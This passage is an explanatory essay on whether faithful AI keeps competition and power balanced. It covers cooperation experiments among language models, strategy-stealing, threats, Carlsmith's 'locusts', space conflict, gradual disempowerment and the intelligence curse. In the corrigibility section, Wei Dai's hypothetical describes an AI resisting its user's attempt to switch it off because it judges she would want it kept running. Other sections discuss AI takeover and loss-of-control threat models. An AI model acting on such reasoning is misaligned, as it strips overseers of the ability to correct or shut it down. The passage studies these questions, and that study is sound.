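*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which arrangements help AI agents cooperate. Six language models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, much as in the two-firm table. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, so it resembled a faithful agent with a selfish principal. The results table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. Its last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best.

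| Arrangement | All six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | not tested |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

A *mediator* here is a third party that makes moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan everyone can see. For the two firms, the mediator could hold back if both delegate and campaign if only one does. Delegating would then never leave a firm worse off. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

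Without any arrangement, nearly all the models chose selfishly throughout, except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Greater skill therefore seems to have made the problem worse, although the models understood that cooperating could benefit them once there was a contract or mediator. The weak results for records of past behavior are a concern for large markets, where agents often deal with strangers. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

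The gains from contracts were also uneven. A version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114 per cent of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers found sometimes "overly nice", earned 56 per cent. Contracts can end a loss that everyone wants to avoid while the better negotiator still gets most of the benefit.

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to step in earlier, when principals choose their agents. In their main example, two parties to a contract can each use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also buy a tool that shows market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second party buys the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would have done better with strong models and no tool, which would have given them 3.91 and 4.23.

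If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose the cheap model, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which Madmon and Tennenholtz count as an improvement. But the second party is slightly worse off, so only the first prefers the ban. If the first party also paid the second 0.10, both would prefer it.

They also used data from bargaining between 13 real models. When a simulated platform allowed only Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, the total payoff rose by about 11 per cent. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for principals who followed the advice, raised it by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total payoff. But if the outdated model stayed on the list, both principals might settle on it and do worse than with no mediator. A mediator can cause a loss by getting a small detail wrong.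 A platform that sells models also has its own interest in which ones it recommends.

A market's rules can also ensure that agents gain nothing by misreporting what they want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied rules for pairing up participants, such as workers and employers, and found that AI agents came closer to the designer's intended result under rules of this kind. Results might differ in larger markets with changing preferences and repeated dealings, according to the study.

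Simulations can also make a safeguard look better than it is. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) re-examined a simulated market in which guardrails seemed to produce large benefits. Much of the effect depended on the software around the agents. In tests with scripted sellers, guardrails increased total welfare only when sellers had a particular way of destroying it. Otherwise, the guardrails could only redistribute welfare or reduce it. *CoopEval* avoids part of this problem because it sets every payoff in advance, but it also enforces contracts automatically, which two countries in an arms race can't count on.

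## Checking for advantages that others cannot copy

Some winning strategies are easy to discover but hard to copy, because copying them would require other people to give up something they care about. Suppose two firms with equally good AI systems compete to supply a city with batteries. One buys cobalt from mines that use forced labour, so it can charge 10 per cent less. The other firm's AI also identifies these mines, but its owner refuses to buy from them and loses the contract. An agreement to avoid such mines would help her and hurt her rival, so the two firms can't negotiate a solution as they could if both were wasting money on advertising against each other.

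Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may be unable to build AI that does what they want, which we rule out here by assuming faithful AI. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the others into three groups. In the first, some goals make it easier to gain influence. In the second, the total available to all parties isn't fixed, so one party can gain by threatening to destroy it. In the third, people want things besides influence, such as staying alive and keeping in touch with one another.

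### Threats

Suppose a group with 1 of the world's 100 units of resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the majority concedes, it keeps 50 units. If it refuses, it keeps 99 units with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, where p is the chance that refusal brings destruction. A majority that cares only about its own expected share concedes when

50 > 99(1 − p)

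which means when p is above about 0.49. Smaller demands succeed with much less credible threats:

| The group demands | The majority concedes if p is above |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 1% |
| 10 units | 9% |
| 50 units | 49% |
| 90 units | 90% |

The majority gains little by making the same threat, because it would risk 99 units to win one. People who care whether the world survives in someone else's hands are in an even weaker position. For example, if the majority valued each unit the group held half as much as one of its own, it would give up 50 units once p passed about 0.25.

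Suppose the group would carry out its threat after any refusal and lose its single unit along with everything else. Its expected holding is then 50 times the chance that the majority concedes, compared with 1 if it makes no threat. It therefore gains on average by threatening if the majority concedes more than 2 per cent of the time. If the group knows that the majority never concedes, it has no reason to make a threat, because it could only lose what it has. Conceding encourages more threats, because other small groups learn that threats work. If five of them in turn each took half of what the majority had left, the majority would end up with about 3 units.

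The majority has to adopt this policy and make it known before the threat arrives. Once the threat has been made, giving in increases the majority's expected share if p is above 0.49, so an AI that followed its principal's current wishes would do so. The principal would have to tell it in advance to ignore any later order to give in. The policy also fails against a group that has already committed to the threat without first checking how the majority would respond, and against anyone who would welcome the destruction. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

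### Recklessness and ruthless means

A reckless party accepts some risk of destruction without wanting it. Suppose there are 100 units in total, and a new technology would let its user take 5 units in all from everyone else, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. Someone with 1 unit would expect to end up with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units by using it. Someone with 95 units would expect to end up with 0.9 × 100 = 90, so she is better off not using it. The small party therefore gains from a strategy that the large one can't profitably copy, and everyone else's combined expected holding falls from 99 units to about 85.

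Christiano doesn't think recklessness matters much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. If he is right, the 10 per cent risk in the example is far too high. At 0.1 per cent, the technology would do little expected harm, and the large party could use it too. Recklessness is a lasting advantage only when the risk is large enough to deter careful people. Carlsmith adds that some people may gain because they never think about the consequences, even if they would be appalled by them.

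The battery firm that buys from forced labour gains because its rival has a moral limit, not because it risks anyone's survival. In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith gives lying, cheating and stealing as examples of what one side may be willing to do and the other not. The most effective strategy might also cause harm directly, through exploitation or tyranny, which a good principal would count as a loss and a bad one would not. He doubts that the success of liberal societies over the past century settles whether goodness can compete, since people have tried only a small fraction of possible political strategies.

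Wei Dai raised an extreme version, in which an AI gathers resources by running huge numbers of programs that suffer. It might even choose this method so that nobody with a conscience could copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

How much wealth someone loses by having scruples depends on whether the loss recurs. Someone who refuses one profitable but cruel deal loses that profit once. But if her scruples cut the growth of her wealth by 1 percentage point every year, a rival without them who started with the same wealth would be about 1.65 times as rich after 50 years and 2.7 times as rich after a century. Scruples can also increase her wealth, since people prefer to deal with someone who keeps promises. And Carlsmith admits that he is free to choose the rival in his examples; someone with terrible aims may also have scruples.

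### Bodies, minds and successors

An AI that serves people has to secure their food, air and protection from disease. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people rely on. That AI's machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so it could be vulnerable too. But an AI instructed to do what a particular human wants has an extra liability, because it needs that human alive to learn what they want.

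Among human principals, those with less to protect have the advantage. That might be someone with a well-stocked shelter, or a trust whose AI follows a dead founder's instructions. An ordinary family can't copy either. Christiano thinks people could, as a last resort, go into storage and come back later. He calls this workable and thinks it almost certainly won't be needed, but he expects most people would be very unhappy in a world that required it.

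An opponent can misdirect a principal's AI without killing her, by changing what she wants. People could avoid this by cutting themselves off from each other, but most would rather keep talking and accept the risk. This favors people whose ideas are easiest to argue for. For example, a movement that wants as many members as possible can explain its aim in a sentence and measure its progress every week. Both are harder for a movement that wants its members to live well, and it can't copy the first movement without changing its aim.

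Simple goals are also easier to build organisations around. Christiano worries that society could pursue elaborate versions of short-term measures if large groups work best that way. He thinks organisations are currently much weaker than people in this respect. A company of 10,000 may be smarter than any one person, but most of its influence passes to employees and shareholders as wages and dividends, which they use as they like. He considers this a real problem, though a smaller one than aligning AI.

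Values also change from one generation to the next. This gives an advantage to people who don't mind what their successors want, since they don't have to spend effort controlling them. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future, who has hardly any way to make later generations carry them out. A noble who trusts later generations to be wiser only has to make sure that civilisation does nothing rash.

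Christiano regards this as the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he worries about it roughly a tenth as much as about other kinds of drift. Earlier generations gave way to later ones, so he thinks it fair for the current generation to give way to the next. In 2019, he also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover optional. He is more uneasy about genetic engineering, or about technology and culture together changing people in ways nobody today would recognise as progress.

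### Carlsmith's locusts

Carlsmith thinks the hardest rival is a "locust", someone whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Even a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to help end a wasteful race for other galaxies.

Suppose burning a galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1 per cent faster. Neither humans nor the paperclip maximiser would want to do this, because they need galaxies for something else. The locust wants to burn galaxies, so it would burn every one it reached. By the time its rivals had made 100 journeys, it would have made 101, and it would reach every disputed galaxy first. Its rivals could keep up only by burning the galaxies they had hoped to use. They could offer it nothing for slowing down, and it would welcome an arms race because more galaxies would burn.

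Carlsmith concedes that it is somewhat unfair to test strategy-stealing against the most awkward value system imaginable. The claim would have to be very strong to hold against every possible rival, and perhaps nobody will ever create a locust. But he sees pressure toward such values, because someone who comes to love money or territory for its own sake will tend to collect more of it than someone who wants to spend it. Competition can therefore favour people who mistake the means for the end, and faithful AI would give them very capable help.

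He also asks how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and if any mind that reflects on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem, but it would still contain war, and he sees no reason to expect them to care for the weak. He thinks people shouldn't take the chance, because such a world could plausibly be terrible.

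### Whether distance protects the defender

Locusts matter much less if the people who reach a galaxy first can keep it using few resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith said he was no expert on the physics but was struck by how confident people were.

The case for the defender rests on distance. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. An attacker there who fired a laser at the Milky Way would be aiming by light that was 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Over those 5 million years, a space habitat that had changed its speed by just 1 kilometre per second at the start could move 17 light years from where the attacker expected it. A projectile could correct its course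 on the way, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light it would arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender would only need to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake in full view before fighting defenders with all their factories nearby.

These advantages shrink when targets are close together or can't move. Planets and stars follow predictable paths, so a civilisation that stayed near them would be easy to hit. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whichever side seizes the initiative, and that states defend themselves best there by counterattacking at once. Kleitz accepts that this gives each side more reason to strike first, but thinks deterrence and arms control can keep war from becoming inevitable. *Colder Wars* is more pessimistic. It argues that the threat of retaliation won't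 work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, calls his picture of a lawless struggle between space settlements largely flawed. It warns that taking such fears too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

Defending a galaxy against conquest is also easier than defending it against someone who only wants to destroy it, as Jordan Stone, a doctoral student, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. His most extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. He gives it a 50 per cent chance of being physically possible.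 If somebody could trigger it, neither distance nor hiding would help, because it would arrive without warning. Distance may therefore protect galaxies from a locust that needs to capture them, but not from a group that threatens to destroy them.

### Inheriting the principal's mistakes

An AI can also put its principal at a disadvantage by deferring to her mistakes and short-sightedness, as Wei Dai objected. He saw a basic tension between long-term success and *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets its principal correct it and remain in control. Suppose a saver overrules good advice once a year and loses 1 per cent of her wealth each time. After 50 years she has about 60 per cent of what she could have had. A rival who lets an AI decide everything avoids this loss, and the saver can do the same only by giving up control.

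Christiano answered that the AI should serve its user's *preferences on reflection*, roughly what she would want after thinking the matter through under ideal conditions, which may differ from what she says when asked. He calls these preferences "short-term" because they concern the near future, such as having money, knowledge and control next year, but they need not be hasty. Another commenter counted six senses in which the two men might be using "short" and "long". If a user wants to control her company but can't tell whether she still does, the AI has to make sure that she really does, whatever she believes. If she would agree on reflection that her rivals are collecting more useful resources than she is, her AI should collect those resources too.

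Wei Dai then asked what would happen if the user tried to switch the AI off and the AI concluded that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. The AI might resist her. An earlier definition of corrigibility, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, required an AI to tolerate this kind of correction. Christiano replied that corrigibility is only one of the things people may want on reflection. He added that it might be wise to always enforce it, even where people would prefer something else on reflection, because the AI could be wrong about what they would want.

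Wei Dai also doubted that knowing one is falling behind is enough to catch up. A person playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that her opponent keeps getting better positions, but she can't do anything about it unless she hands all her moves to an AI that plays to win. Christiano thought that if the user and her AI both understood this argument, the AI should do no worse than its rivals, because copying them would be better by the user's own standards.

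His answer makes faithful AI more competitive by moving decisions away from the person it serves. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against treating a user's predicted decision as a real one. Broad instructions like those Christiano suggested would partly solve this problem. The saver could tell her AI to invest as it thinks best and report to her once a year, so that her present wish and her long-term interest coincide. But she would then depend on it for choices she can't check, and someone willing to delegate sooner or more completely would still have an advantage over her.

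### Destructive power in many hands

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that a world with many human-directed superintelligences may not be stable. He expects the first very capable systems to follow orders, because such systems seem easier to build than ones with good values of their own and because the people in charge of AI projects like power. If progress is gradual, no early project will be able to stop all the others without great risk, because it would have to sabotage them with software and then watch everyone closely, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. More and more people would therefore control an AI that can improve itself.

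Any principal could tell their AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, improve itself there and attack once it had an effective weapon. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. The most vicious principal gains. People who hope for peace can't copy this strategy without starting the war they want to avoid.

Even if each person is unlikely to attack, the risk adds up when many people could. If each of N controllers independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking each year, the probability of no attack in t years is 0.999^(Nt).

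| Controllers | No attack in 10 years | No attack in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | practically zero |

Herd offers the nine countries with nuclear weapons as an example of a similar standoff, which the world has survived so far. Stone applies the same reasoning to a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent star systems and concludes that a catastrophe is almost certain eventually, because one star system is enough to cause it.

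The calculation assumes that any attack succeeds. If defenders could stop 99 out of 100, a thousand controllers would be only as dangerous as ten. Herd doubts that better network security would help much, since an attacker could build up in secret and invent weapons the defenders had never seen. But defenders also have self-improving AI, and far more resources to run it on. A hidden project with a thousandth of everyone else's resources would catch up in about 11 months if it doubled its resources every month while everyone else doubled theirs every year. If both grew at the same rate, it would never catch up. Herd's conclusion therefore holds only if the attacker grows faster than people with equally good AI, or if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending.

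Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. This rise is limited evidence that cheap, capable agents give more people the means to do damage. But the attackers mostly used familiar methods, only faster and at lower cost, and ordinary security measures still worked against most of the attacks. We can therefore infer little from the rise about weapons against which no defence exists.

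After two days of discussion, Herd changed part of his forecast. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups with such AI would probably try to stop others from getting it, even at considerable risk. He also thought a handful of superintelligences under a few governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found ways to cooperate that nobody had yet proposed.

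### Forbidding a strategy instead of copying it

People don't have to copy a strategy if they can stop others from using it. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, wrote in a summary of Christiano's post that people with 99 per cent of the world's resources could do better by agreeing to shut down an unaligned AI than by imitating it. Similarly, in the battery contract example, if the city bans goods made with forced labour and checks the mines, the scrupulous owner can compete without changing her values.

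Bans work best against conduct that others can see and that takes time to prepare. Inspectors can look for a doomsday weapon before its owner makes a threat, and a licensing rule can keep a risky technology away from reckless users. It is much harder to write a rule against ideas that spread because they are simple, or to make a saver follow better advice. To deal with locusts, Carlsmith would consider forbidding anyone to create agents with their values, and perhaps limiting growth, military build-up or settlement in space. He admitted, when a questioner raised aliens, that a society that restrained itself could still lose to outsiders who hadn't. On Earth, countries that join an agreement could likewise lose to those that stay out.

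Preventing secret preparations would require a great deal of surveillance. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is preparing an attack. A monitoring system that catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would miss 80 of the 8,000 attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people. If a single attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, missing 80 is far too many, and making the system more sensitive would normally mean flagging even more innocent people.

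Herd considers surveillance by a coalition of AI systems and the people who direct them. He hopes encryption might preserve some privacy but doesn't know whether that is possible. Stone would need even more extensive surveillance, with coordinated superintelligences observing all activity across the galaxy. He thinks it would have to be in place before the first settlers left for another star, since a warning sent afterwards could take thousands of years to reach them.

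Carlsmith accepts that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned. But the prospect frightens him, and he compares it to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to imagine it being used wisely, but they may get totalitarianism, or stagnation in which established groups use the rules to keep out newcomers. A majority could also use the power to ban locusts against harmless ways of life it dislikes.

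Whoever enforces a moratorium needs at least some of the powers they deny to others. In the outcome Herd hopes for, the first people with superhuman AI declare a worldwide moratorium, use their own systems to enforce it, and promise to share the benefits. They would then have an advantage that nobody else could legally copy, and everyone else would depend on them to keep the promise.

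## Checking whether most people keep any say

A promise to share the benefits of AI is worth more if the people waiting for their share can punish whoever breaks it. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money, soldiers can refuse to fire and voters can replace a government. People have this power, called *leverage*, because firms and states need their work, taxes, votes or consent.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect whether those in charge stay in charge. A state that lives on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rivals wanted to hire them too. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, writes in *The Political-Economic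 Risks of AI* that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution.

Faithful AI can remove these reasons while doing exactly what its principals ask. Suppose the example society's government taxes all income at 30 per cent, and automation then raises income tenfold and ends wages.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue that comes from wages | 65% | 0% |
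| Tax revenue that comes from the 60 workers | 41% | 5% |
| Tax revenue that comes from the owner | 15% | 40% |
| Output lost if the workers strike (with σ at 1) | 45% | 0% |
| Workers' share of the votes | 60% | 60% |

The workers still have a majority, and they now pay 15 units of tax, up from 12. But the government would lose little if they stopped paying, whereas the owner could take 40 per cent of its revenue with him by moving abroad.

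Officials and soldiers have another kind of leverage, because a leader needs people to carry out an illegal order. Suppose an order needs 50 officials, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is only 8 per cent. If AI systems that obey the leader take over 45 of these jobs, the chance that the remaining five officials all comply is 77 per cent. In practice, officials watch what their colleagues do, so their choices aren't independent, but replacing them still removes people who might have refused.

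People can lose leverage without losing all say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. A very unequal society need not meet either condition. The 60 workers still have a say if they can vote to tax the owner and the tax authority still collects the money. But a society that holds regular elections could meet both conditions if the government ignored the results.

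### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people might lose their say without a coup or a machine uprising. People influence society partly through deliberate choices, such as what to buy and whom to vote for, and partly because society can't run without them. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

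The process starts in the economy. Employers replace workers with cheaper AI systems, so most people lose their wages and much of their power as customers. They also lose their say in economic decisions, such as which factories to build, because AI systems decide faster and better.

In culture, AI systems come to produce most of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, a belief that stopped people from working or raising children also weakened the group that held it, which kept culture within limits people could live with. Once machines do the work, a group can hold such beliefs and stay rich.

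Governments need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Human judgement may eventually look like a source of delay or a security risk.

A loss in one area can speed up losses in the others, even when every AI system faithfully serves its principal. Suppose a haulage company replaces all the drivers in a small town with AI. The drivers stop paying union dues, so the union can no longer afford a lawyer. The local newspaper loses subscribers and fills its pages with AI-written articles that suit its largest advertiser, the haulage company. When the council proposes to close the retraining centre, hardly anyone hears about it in time to object, and the closure makes it harder for the drivers to find other work.

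Some steps in the argument need AI systems that fail their principals, but others don't:

| Step | Does it need unfaithful AI? |
|---|---|
| Employers replace workers | No |
| People with little capital lose economic influence | No |
| AI systems themselves end up with most of the wealth | Yes, unless people choose to give it to them |
| AI systems produce most culture | No |
| AI systems manipulate the public | No, if they serve an advertiser or a party; yes, if they serve the person they manipulate |
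| Governments stop needing most citizens | No |
| Owners and political leaders lose control too | Disputed |

Whether faithful AI would leave a few people in charge or nobody depends on the disputed last row. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that governments may stop serving citizens whose work has no value. But it argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, whose own AI can invest it for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. The critique therefore predicts that power will concentrate among humans. It estimates that everyone losing power despite faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from unfaithful AI.

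A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, but are happy to buy shares because companies mostly act in their interests. AI-run companies could likewise pass most of their surplus to their owners.

Kulveit replied to the critique by arguing that people can keep formal ownership of something after losing control over it. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in what customs duties their officials collected and how the money was spent. The present king has almost none, though the authority still collects money in his name. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and without noticing. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. The history shows that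 a title doesn't protect its holder, but the power went to other people who had organised to take it. It therefore supports a forecast that power will move between humans better than a forecast that all humans will lose it.

Kulveit's question about governments is harder to answer. If a government's AI systems are faithful to the state as an institution, it isn't clear which human can overrule them, and ministers may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are faithful to one person, such as the president, a republic could turn into a personal dictatorship. He says both the state and its citizens would resist that. The phrase "faithful to the government" therefore doesn't specify whether the principal is a minister, the cabinet, parliament or the constitution, and their demands can conflict.

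Competition could push leaders to give up control even if they know the danger. Suppose one group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a rival tells its AI to do the same but keep humans in charge. If keeping humans in charge slows the rival down and only the stronger group survives, the group that gave up control will survive. But if both can survive, the rival loses only some growth. Its members also have a selfish reason to accept slower growth, because they want to keep their own power. As with the production web that Critch described, complete loss of control requires both strong competition and a failure to agree on limits.

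The outcome of this dispute matters less to most people than it seems. A worker whose taxes and labour nobody needs has little influence whether or not a few executives remain in control. Their control may still affect whether she gets anything to live on, since they could decide to support her.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil. Both need a lot of capital to develop, are likely to be controlled by a few organisations, and can bring in money without most people's work. Many countries rich in oil or minerals grow slowly and have high poverty, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. A ruler who sells oil gains little by educating people whose taxes he doesn't need. The *intelligence curse* is the same loss of incentive once AI produces most income.

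This makes the usual examples of safe jobs less reassuring. Parents may always want human teachers, but somebody has to pay the teachers. A government that funded schools to raise future tax revenue would no longer get that revenue, and parents without wages couldn't pay instead. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does, because AI won't run out and will replace the people who manage it. A state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind states that didn't.

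Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people, though. The essays cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each kept the same autocrat from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

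Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats against the ruler. A ruler who fears revolt spends money on public services to prevent it, while one who doesn't can keep the money. Oman therefore did well on the floor test without giving people much say. Oman also shows that a government can need its people's consent even when it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this need for consent would protect anyone in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the ruler could detect nearly every threat early and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. A ruler who provides services to prevent revolt can also go back to repression later.

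Norway is the best-known case of a country that kept its government accountable despite great oil wealth. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. In a 2019 study cited by Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

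This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway has never stopped relying on its taxpayers. Only about 30 per cent of state revenue comes from oil. Norwegians kept working, paying tax and staffing the government, so they still had leverage. Norway shows that voters can control a large windfall while the state also needs their work and taxes, but not whether votes alone would be enough. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* adds that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine themselves think that institutional solutions alone won't be stable.

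AI also differs from oil in that an AI company has to stay ahead of competitors, while an oil field keeps its value even if its owner does nothing. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes down the price and the gains go to customers. This weakens the idea that AI companies will make easy profits. It does less to protect people's leverage over the state, which could still fund itself by taxing whoever owned the robots and land.

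### Power in the hands of whoever gives the orders

Faithful AI also poses a more direct danger than the slowly changing incentives discussed so far, because it carries out its operator's wishes, whatever they are. The operator gains power as the AI becomes more capable, and someone with a near-monopoly on such AI could have more power than any technology gives anyone now. They could use that power for conquest or for a dictatorship that no rival could end. A dictator might even give the AI so much freedom to deal with opponents that he could not take back control.

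Laws could limit who may use the most capable systems and for what. But a system faithful to a political leader is like a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. If he breaks the rules, other people have to stop him, and his AI makes that harder. A possible correction is to build the system to refuse to help him break them.

This danger also lasts longer than the danger of unfaithful AI, because it returns whenever a new leader takes over or a current one changes their mind. The danger of unfaithful AI mostly disappears once engineers learn to build faithful systems reliably. If the chance of somebody using such power to end democracy were 1 per cent each year, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent.

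Having several operators would make it harder for one of them to dominate the world, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the people living under each of them, just as a balance of power between two dictators gives their subjects no vote. Carvalho therefore asks who controls those who control the AI. He describes AI companies so important to other industries that they could cause the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to their systems. In his scenario, the power to strike passes from workers to the owners of the AI that replaced them. The market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Tully and colleagues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces.

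Officials could keep their formal powers in such a world. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a case in which they still sign decisions, but the digital infrastructure determines which policies are possible. For example, a minister might have the authority to raise pensions, but only the payment system's supplier could make the necessary changes to it, and they might take two years.

Governments don't need very capable AI to weaken people's say. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across regimes and found that features that help authoritarian rule aren't closely tied to regime type. These features include combining large amounts of personal data, linking administrative systems to military ones, relying too much on automation and leaving gaps in oversight. A democracy that builds such a system for welfare payments may leave it to a later, less democratic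 government.

### Whether faithful advisers would prevent the loss

If everyone had a faithful AI, it could warn them before they lost their influence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* that giving everyone such an AI early enough would solve most of the problem. Each person's AI representative could invest their savings competitively and notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. It would also point out when the person seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards.

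A commenter on his post doubts the timing can work. While AI systems are limited, skilled lawyers and officials with plenty of time and money will use them best. By the time the systems are so good that the user's skill no longer matters, workers will have lost their jobs and most of their leverage. The commenter also asks what a representative could do for a menial worker who has nothing to bargain with because robots do everything better than she can.

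A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people in this position to monkeys whose forest lies next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them and can see when companies or governments start to ignore their interests, but sincerity gives the representatives nothing to bargain with. Human workers have more bargaining power than the monkeys because they can vote and own property, and an adviser's warning is useful to them as long as they keep those powers.

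In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit accepts that representatives would help somewhat, but points out that companies and states would have them too. He imagines that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's power to act, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. If AI doubled what individuals could do and tripled what companies and states could do, individuals' share would fall to 50 per cent, even though each could do more than before.

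He gives two reasons to expect organisations to gain more. First, companies now rely on human brains, so a clever person who sues one faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them. Once both sides use AI lawyers, a company that can pay for much more computing will have a better one than she does. Second, organisations lose a lot of information when thousands of employees have to work together, but AI systems serving one company could share everything. Systems serving thousands of people with different wishes would find it harder to agree.

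Easier bargaining might reduce this second disadvantage. If 10,000 residents can form a coalition in seconds, as Krier suggests, 60 workers' agents should be able to organise a vote. One commenter on Kulveit's post proposes giving every citizen an equally powerful representative in a government-run assembly. Another commenter, on Greenblatt's post, points out that the powerful aren't a single group either. Politicians and business leaders fight each other and need allies, so some of them would gain by defending people's interests. That has often helped people without much money, but it works only while their support is useful, which again makes the vote important.

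Advisers would also have to compete with everything else that influences people. According to the online critique, human owners will keep control of culture because they pay for it. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want to buy. For example, he says that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, though he is far richer than they are. Another reply is that humans would still own the systems that produce culture. That would limit what AI systems could do on their own behalf, but not what a party or company could do with them. A person might also prefer an adviser that flatters her, and one that does as she wishes won't tell her about dangers she has asked it not to mention.

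### Rights, resistance and cheap needs

Legal rights are the main thing most people would still have. In the example society, the workers could use their 60 votes to tax the owner even if nobody needed their labour, but courts and officials would have to enforce the result. The critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks why relying on legal rights would make people more dependent on the state, since property and wages already depend completely on its protection. The reason is that a government funded by taxes on wages loses money if it lets employers cheat their workers, but after automation it could cancel the workers' shares or benefits and lose almost nothing.

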